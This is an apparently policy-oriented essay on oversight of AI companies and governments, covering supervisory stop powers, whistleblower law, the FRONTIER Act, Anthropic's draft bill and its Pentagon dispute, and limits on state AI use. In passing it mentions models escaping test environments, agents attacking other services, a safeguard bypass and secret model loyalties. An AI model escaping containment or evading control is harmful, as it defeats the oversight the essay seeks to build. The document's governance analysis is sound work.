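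An AI supervisor could face the same choice if hospitals, banks and government offices all relied on one company's models. Switching off a model might do immediate harm, while the danger from leaving it on would be uncertain. The supervisor therefore needs intermediate powers, such as limiting a model's access to the internet, freezing the number of users or postponing the next training run. In 2023, OpenAI's directors made the opposite mistake from FINMA by starting with the most extreme measure.

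It would also help to decide in advance which findings require action. For example, a supervisor that must halt a release whenever a model escapes its test environment twice does not have to find the courage to do so during a crisis. Fixed rules can be too strict or too lax, so the supervisor should be able to depart from them after publishing a reason. The company should also rehearse a shutdown with outside observers present, because staff may discover only then that nobody knows how to stop thousands of agents without damaging other services.

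### Staff who report concerns

Employees can see a problem before any outsider and do not need an executive's permission to recognise it, so they are especially important if the board, the auditor and the supervisor have all been captured. In 2026 the public learned that OpenAI had ignored security warnings because staff spoke to journalists. The board's case against Altman in 2023 also began with senior employees, though most of their colleagues later took his side.

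Employees who speak up may risk their shares or their jobs. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who would not sign, said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand after the story came out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former researcher, said the company had reprimanded him for sending board members a memo about weak security, and later fired him partly because of it. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his firing.

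A 2025 California law, SB 53, bars advanced AI developers from punishing some employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger connected with a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and pass reports to their officers and directors at least every three months. This gives directors information that does not depend on what the chief executive chooses to tell them.

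The special protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed strange network traffic would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The law's new protections also don't cover telling a journalist, which is how several of the problems of 2026 became public. A quarterly summary is too slow for an emergency, so staff also need a way to contact directors immediately.

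Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording objections before each important decision and having the supervisor keep the objector's name confidential. The public would see that somebody had objected and which executive had gone ahead anyway. They compare this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production and nobody may punish them for it. An AI company could give its staff a similar power to stop an experiment that was going wrong. Letting any one employee block a release for long would be riskier, because employees can be mistaken, hold a grudge or work for a competitor. An employee's report should lead to a prompt investigation by someone outside the chain of command, with a brief pause if the possible harm is severe.

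If AI systems take over more of the work at AI companies, fewer people will be able to report a model's secret loyalty. Companies could respond by requiring several people from different teams to follow each major training run, even when AI systems do most of the technical work.

### Binding one company while others race

The main objection to all these arrangements is that a company that is stopped may lose to rivals that continue. It could give up years of work without making the world any safer. TIME quoted Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, on the "very clear economic advantage" of having the best model on the market for longer. He also said that more time for testing gives the company more confidence that a launch is safe, so the commercial and safety aims can conflict.

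Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $183 million a day. If a 30-day delay to a new model reduced revenue by 5 per cent over that period, Anthropic would lose about $270 million. It has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. The founders' majority can protect Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but Anthropic must still pay for that computing power.

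A pause in training could do more than delay a release. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. A few lost months could then put it further and further behind. Amodei has said that democratic countries' perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much their companies can slow down.

Rosenbacke and his co-authors accept much of this. They propose that the stop powers over training and releases take effect only after a set number of companies have signed, as some treaties do. If there were five leading companies and the contract needed four signatures, none of the four would have to accept the restrictions alone, but the fifth could refuse to sign and gain from every pause the others made. A signatory facing an expensive stop could also withdraw or move the work to another country.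 Rosenbacke and his co-authors suggest that investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers refuse to deal with companies that leave, but admit that lasting control over unwilling companies requires law.

The objection is much weaker for the other measures, and companies have no good competitive reason to wait for their rivals before taking them. Publishing who can stop a release reveals nothing that would help a competitor build a better model. Protecting employees from retaliation places little burden on a company unless those employees have something serious to report. Stopping agents that have escaped a test may even save the company money, since an attack on another business can bring lawsuits and lost customers.

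Some customers may also prefer a supervised company. A hospital has to explain its decisions to patients and regulators, so it has a reason to ask who checked the model it uses. Individual chatbot users are less likely to ask, and a government in a military race may care more about speed. A company could win cautious customers by accepting a supervisor, but their business probably would not be enough to make it accept a long halt to its most valuable training run.

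## Government power to block AI, and limits on government

A contract between AI companies binds only the companies that sign it, while a government can stop almost anyone in its territory. But the government can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and its own army and police use AI. A law that lets officials block a model must therefore also limit what those officials can do.

### The June 2026 shutdown

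In June 2026 the US government blocked two AI models without any law written for the purpose. On June 12 the Commerce Department, which runs the country's export controls, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreign nationals on its own staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

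The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that another US company had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The bypass gave users access to the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models shared it. On June 26 Commerce let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it withdrew the whole order, according to Digital Policy Alert.

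The episode showed that officials can stop a model within a day. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Other developers could not tell what would prompt a similar order against them. The legal basis was doubtful because Commerce had advised companies for years that remote use of software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. Some observers suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out because of its dispute with the Pentagon, but without a published reason, outsiders could not check whether this was true.

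### Four ways to block a model

The main proposal for putting this power into law is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August one of the sponsors wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. No AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month.

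The Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an attack or serious crime by an AI system without human oversight, or a model evading control. The power covers training and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to a research model like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. But the Secretary would have to show that the model might do far more damage than the attack did.

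The process would have up to three stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for the order.
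3. If the Secretary then makes a full written finding, a final order can run for 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.

The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Before a final order, courts can hear only constitutional objections to the law itself. A Secretary could therefore block a model for 45 days on weak evidence and let the order lapse before any judge had examined that evidence. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but 45 days might be enough to ruin a launch. Congress would receive the order within three days, but the bill requires only final orders to be published.

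Commerce would also write the safety rules, license the outside evaluators and choose who runs the hearing. Montesquieu objected to one body both making and carrying out the laws, and his objection applies here. The bill does include an important restraint. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own process. A developer could sue over an order that broke this rule, but an official might still get around it by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign spies.

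In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes similar thresholds for harm. But Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public.

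Anthropic said the October draft put into law a framework it had published in June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took quite a different approach in an essay from that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs. Models above a threshold of computing power would undergo outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design is safe, whereas the October draft would require the government to show that a model was dangerous.

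Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

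| | Who can block a model | What they have to show | When | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, before Congress | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Before or after release, including training and internal use | A hearing run by Commerce, then a federal court once the order is final |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | A federal court, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of similar harm | Release or use | In the court that decides whether to block the model |
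| Amodei's proposal, June 2026 | The government, after outside tests | An unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Before or after release | Safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, with no procedure set out |
| EU AI Act, in force | The European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Once the model is on the EU market | The EU's courts |

Penalties matter as well, because a rich company might rather pay a fine than obey an order. The FRONTIER Act's civil fine is at most $10 million per violation per day, only about 5 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The threat of up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order is likely to have more effect.

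### Who tests the model

The two US bills also differ on the evaluators who would warn the government. Both would require an evaluator that finds an imminent danger to tell Commerce within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to be licensed and to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Under Anthropic's draft, they would register and certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

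Gujarat's pollution auditors were officially certified and still filed false reports, so a licence is not enough. A more useful provision of the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce order another assessment at any time to reproduce an evaluator's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But the developer would still hire its own evaluator, as under the Illinois law SB 315. The bill would also protect evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing their licence would be the main penalty for careless work.

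Both bills would override state laws on these subjects, including SB 315. Anthropic's bill would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This could matter soon, because *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. If federal officials were captured or slow, a state could no longer act in their place.

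### Too much power, or too little

Many opponents of a release veto fear that it would protect leading companies from competition. When Amodei published his proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to entrench its dominance. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over more sales. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by requiring ongoing outside assessment only from developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

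Delay is harder to make fair. A company with five models on sale could survive a 45-day order against a sixth, but a start-up with only one model would have nothing to sell. Users also lose if the blocked model would have found security flaws or helped doctors. Amodei complains in his own essay that new drugs usually take seven or eight years to get through regulation, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. An AI regulator could develop the same habits, since people blame officials more readily for approving a dangerous product than for holding back a useful one.

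The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a different objection, arguing that a regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power for later administrations, however good the original intentions. It points out that leading developers already voluntarily let a government centre test their models before release. The June shutdown supports the worry about political power. But it happened without a new law, so avoiding new legislation did not protect developers from arbitrary orders.

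Voluntary testing also does little about a developer that hides a model or ignores the results. In its comments on the longer draft that the FRONTIER Act came from, LawAI wanted stronger federal powers and less interference with state law. It thought the June shutdown had shown the need for rules that were open and legally sound.

Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's draft because they thought officials would rarely be able to meet its burden of proof. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage next month, and a month's delay would cost $1 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the delay is worthwhile, as it would be at any probability above 1 per cent. But a judge who required proof that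 the damage would probably occur would allow the release.

The draft requires a foreseeable risk rather than a probable disaster, so a judge could still block the model in this example. But the two sides could argue about how soon the harm must come to count as "imminent", and the developer would have more experts in court than the government. Delay also favours the developer, because if it publishes the model's weights while the lawyers are preparing, a later order cannot retrieve the copies.

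Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft handles security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does, but he also thinks the company wrote the rest to protect itself from a government that had already targeted it. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

It is reasonable to fear both that the government will block models arbitrarily and that its veto will have no effect. One arrangement could address much of each concern. Commerce could order a stop of about a week on reasonable suspicion, then need a court's approval to extend it. The court would weigh the harm on both sides, and the developer would have to hand over the evidence it held. This would let officials act quickly without letting them keep a model off the market for 45 days on their own judgment.

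The computing threshold is a separate weakness. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that figure but not lower it. As methods improve, a developer will be able to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments both buy and regulate AI, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how those roles can overlap. The US military had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contract prohibited two uses, which it described as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, citing the court's opinion, that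 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline.

The government did much more than end the contract. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, as Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports. On March 3 he formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to suppliers from countries the United States regards as adversaries. His department soon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

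In court the government described a narrower ban, under which contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that other officials were meanwhile trying to give more agencies access to Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. That effort is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company itself was a danger.

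Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. The rulings so far point in opposite directions:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, northern California | Temporarily blocked one designation |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued |
| August | Federal district court, northern California | Ruled for Anthropic on the first designation |
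| September 25 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the California court found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In Washington, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. By that reasoning, nearly any AI company could be a risk, since they all train and update their models. Anthropic differed from the others in refusing to accept the government's terms.

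On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the petition, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, dated November 20, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation still stood then.

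### Should a company have a veto over the state?

The first argument for letting a developer refuse is that the other checks are weak. Military and intelligence work is secret, so legislators and judges may learn of an abuse years later, or never. "Any lawful use" also permits more than it seems to. Amodei points out that US agencies can buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk. AI makes such data far more revealing, and Congress has not closed this legal gap. A developer also knows where its model is unreliable, which matters if the model is going to choose targets.

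Anthropic argued that the government could have bought a different product. The Pentagon had said it did not intend to use Claude for the two forbidden purposes, so the restrictions should have had little effect on it.

But nobody elected the heads of AI companies. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. An elected government needs to know that its weapons will work when it needs them. A company with a veto over military operations could use it to raise prices or help a political ally, and a future owner might have worse motives than Amodei's. The company would also need to know about secret operations to judge whether they broke its rules.

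In practice a developer's veto is weak. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid companies from keeping any data, so a developer may never find out what its model did. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't stop an agency from using them. A rival may also take the contract. Soon after Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, although it said it had secured similar prohibitions.

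A company should be free to decline a sale and to state its limits before signing, as other suppliers can. If the government dislikes the terms, it can buy elsewhere, but it should not be able to punish the refusal by cutting the company off from other customers. A hidden power for the company to switch off or alter a model that soldiers already depend on is much harder to defend, because the company would secretly take part in military decisions.

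Elected legislators should decide which uses to forbid altogether. Feiner reports in *Senate Democrats Draft Bills to Codify AI Ethics Rules* that Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin were drafting bills to write Anthropic's two restrictions into law. Such a law would bind every supplier, and voters could vote out the legislators who wrote it.

### When an order needs fewer people

Officials can check a president by refusing an order, leaking it to a journalist or working slowly. Several military commanders refused orders during South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, and Forethought thinks these refusals probably prevented something worse. Replacing officials with obedient AI is a risk factor for an AI-enabled coup, and it could also weaken these checks gradually and legally.

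In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, law professor Rozenshtein (2025) develops this argument for the United States. Under the "unitary executive" theory, the Constitution gives the president complete control of the executive branch. The Supreme Court has moved towards this view, but nobody can personally supervise nearly 3 million employees. Rozenshtein argues that AI could remove this practical obstacle. An agency could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then have it check whether every memo and recommendation agrees with the president's views. The model could even supply a presidential opinion on questions the president had never considered.

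He gives an early example from 2025, when the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency asked federal employees to describe their weekly achievements and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Similar software could look for signs of dissent in every message employees send. The episode shows that officials were willing to use AI to judge staff, though judging staff is far from controlling all their decisions.

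Rozenshtein also cites a military project in which 20 people using AI did video analysis that had needed 2,000. Suppose an improper order needs the work of everyone in the group, and each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it. The chance that somebody exposes it is about 86 per cent with 2,000 people and about 2 per cent with 20. These figures are only illustrative, because real officials influence one another and a leader can dismiss those who object. But they show how a government could lose most of this protection by needing fewer people, even if officials became no more obedient.

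AI could change enforcement in a similar way. Legislators often set harsh penalties expecting officials to pursue only the serious cases. An AI system that found everyone who had overstayed a visa and prepared a case against each of them would make immigration law much harsher than Congress expected. Courts might see nothing wrong, since the system would be applying the law consistently.

In national security, judges and legislators face what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box". They can't fully understand the AI system, and secrecy rules stop them from seeing what it did. The speed of AI systems makes oversight even harder. In a scenario Rozenshtein describes, a military system detects an intrusion into the electricity grid and launches a counterattack in under a second. An officer learns of the counterattack minutes later, and the president learns of it at breakfast.

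The main counterargument is that slow and reluctant officials also obstruct lawful policies that people voted for. An elected minister can fairly complain if staff quietly ignore instructions. Human officials have also carried out many terrible orders. Forethought adds that AI systems could be easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and leave records automatically. That advantage depends on whether someone outside the executive can read the records. Rozenshtein expects AI to improve government services, and he is more confident about the problem than about his remedies.

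### Limits on the government's own AI

Existing safety laws do little to limit governments' own use of AI. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Forethought notes that only a Pentagon directive governs US autonomous weapons, and that a later administration could rescind it at any time.

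Buying from several independent suppliers reduces the danger that one company will control the state through a hidden loyalty or a sudden refusal, but it can also make an improper order easier to carry out. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 20 per cent chance of agreeing to an abusive use. If the government needs only one of them, its chance of finding a willing supplier is 49 per cent. If it needs any two, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Governments should therefore keep several suppliers for ordinary work, but require systems from at least two of them to approve the most dangerous actions.

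People should have to approve those actions too. Forethought suggests joint authorisation for autonomous weapons, limits on how much force one person can command through them, and technical restrictions on where they can operate. Amodei proposes giving a court or a legal review panel an "off switch". He would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, but he accepts that a democracy may need them against a foreign invader.

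Distinguishing between foreign and domestic use makes joint approval more practical. A judge can't approve each air defence interception, because there may be only seconds to respond, but an order to send armed drones to a protest leaves time for a second decision. The same person should not appoint and dismiss both people whose approval is required, so a judge would be a better choice than another officer. In the United States, a president might argue that requiring joint approval unlawfully restricts the commander-in-chief. Any emergency exception should be short and expire unless the legislature renews it.

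Legislatures can't supervise AI systems they don't understand. Rozenshtein recommends restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions until 1995, and giving judges access to independent AI experts. He also wants an inspector general for AI with clearance to see classified systems. Forethought proposes adding technical fellows in legislators' offices and more staff for the government's auditors.

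Expertise helps overseers only if they can also see how the government uses AI. Forethought proposes logging all government use of AI and automatically sending suspicious cases to a court or a congressional committee. Agencies should not be able to edit the logs. People with security clearance would also need a protected way to tell Congress about abuses. Lawmakers may still choose not to act, especially when their own party controls the executive. Forethought sees the annual defence and intelligence bills as a chance to require such safeguards, because Congress has to pass those bills and can attach conditions to them.

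Amodei suggests that anyone the state prosecutes or regulates should have access to AI at least as capable as the system the state uses against them. Otherwise, a defendant with one overworked lawyer could have to answer thousands of pages of AI-written argument. Somebody would have to pay for this access, and a government might be reluctant to share its strongest model with people it is prosecuting.

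Governments should also disclose the rules their models follow. The published rules for commercial models may not apply to special government versions, and an agency can add its own standing instructions. Citizens need to know whether a police system may search for political opponents, or whether a military system will refuse to help overthrow the constitution. A US executive order already requires agencies to buy truth-seeking, politically neutral models. Forethought would like Congress to turn those requirements into law, along with tests of whether models meet them.

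Publishing some details, such as the exact conditions under which a weapon holds its fire, would help an enemy, so an agency could publish the general rules and show the rest to a court or committee with security clearance. Someone would also need to check that the running model matched the disclosed version, for example by comparing fingerprints of its weights and instructions. A match would not prove that the model obeyed its rules, so outsiders with clearance should test how it responds to unlawful orders before soldiers or police depend on it.
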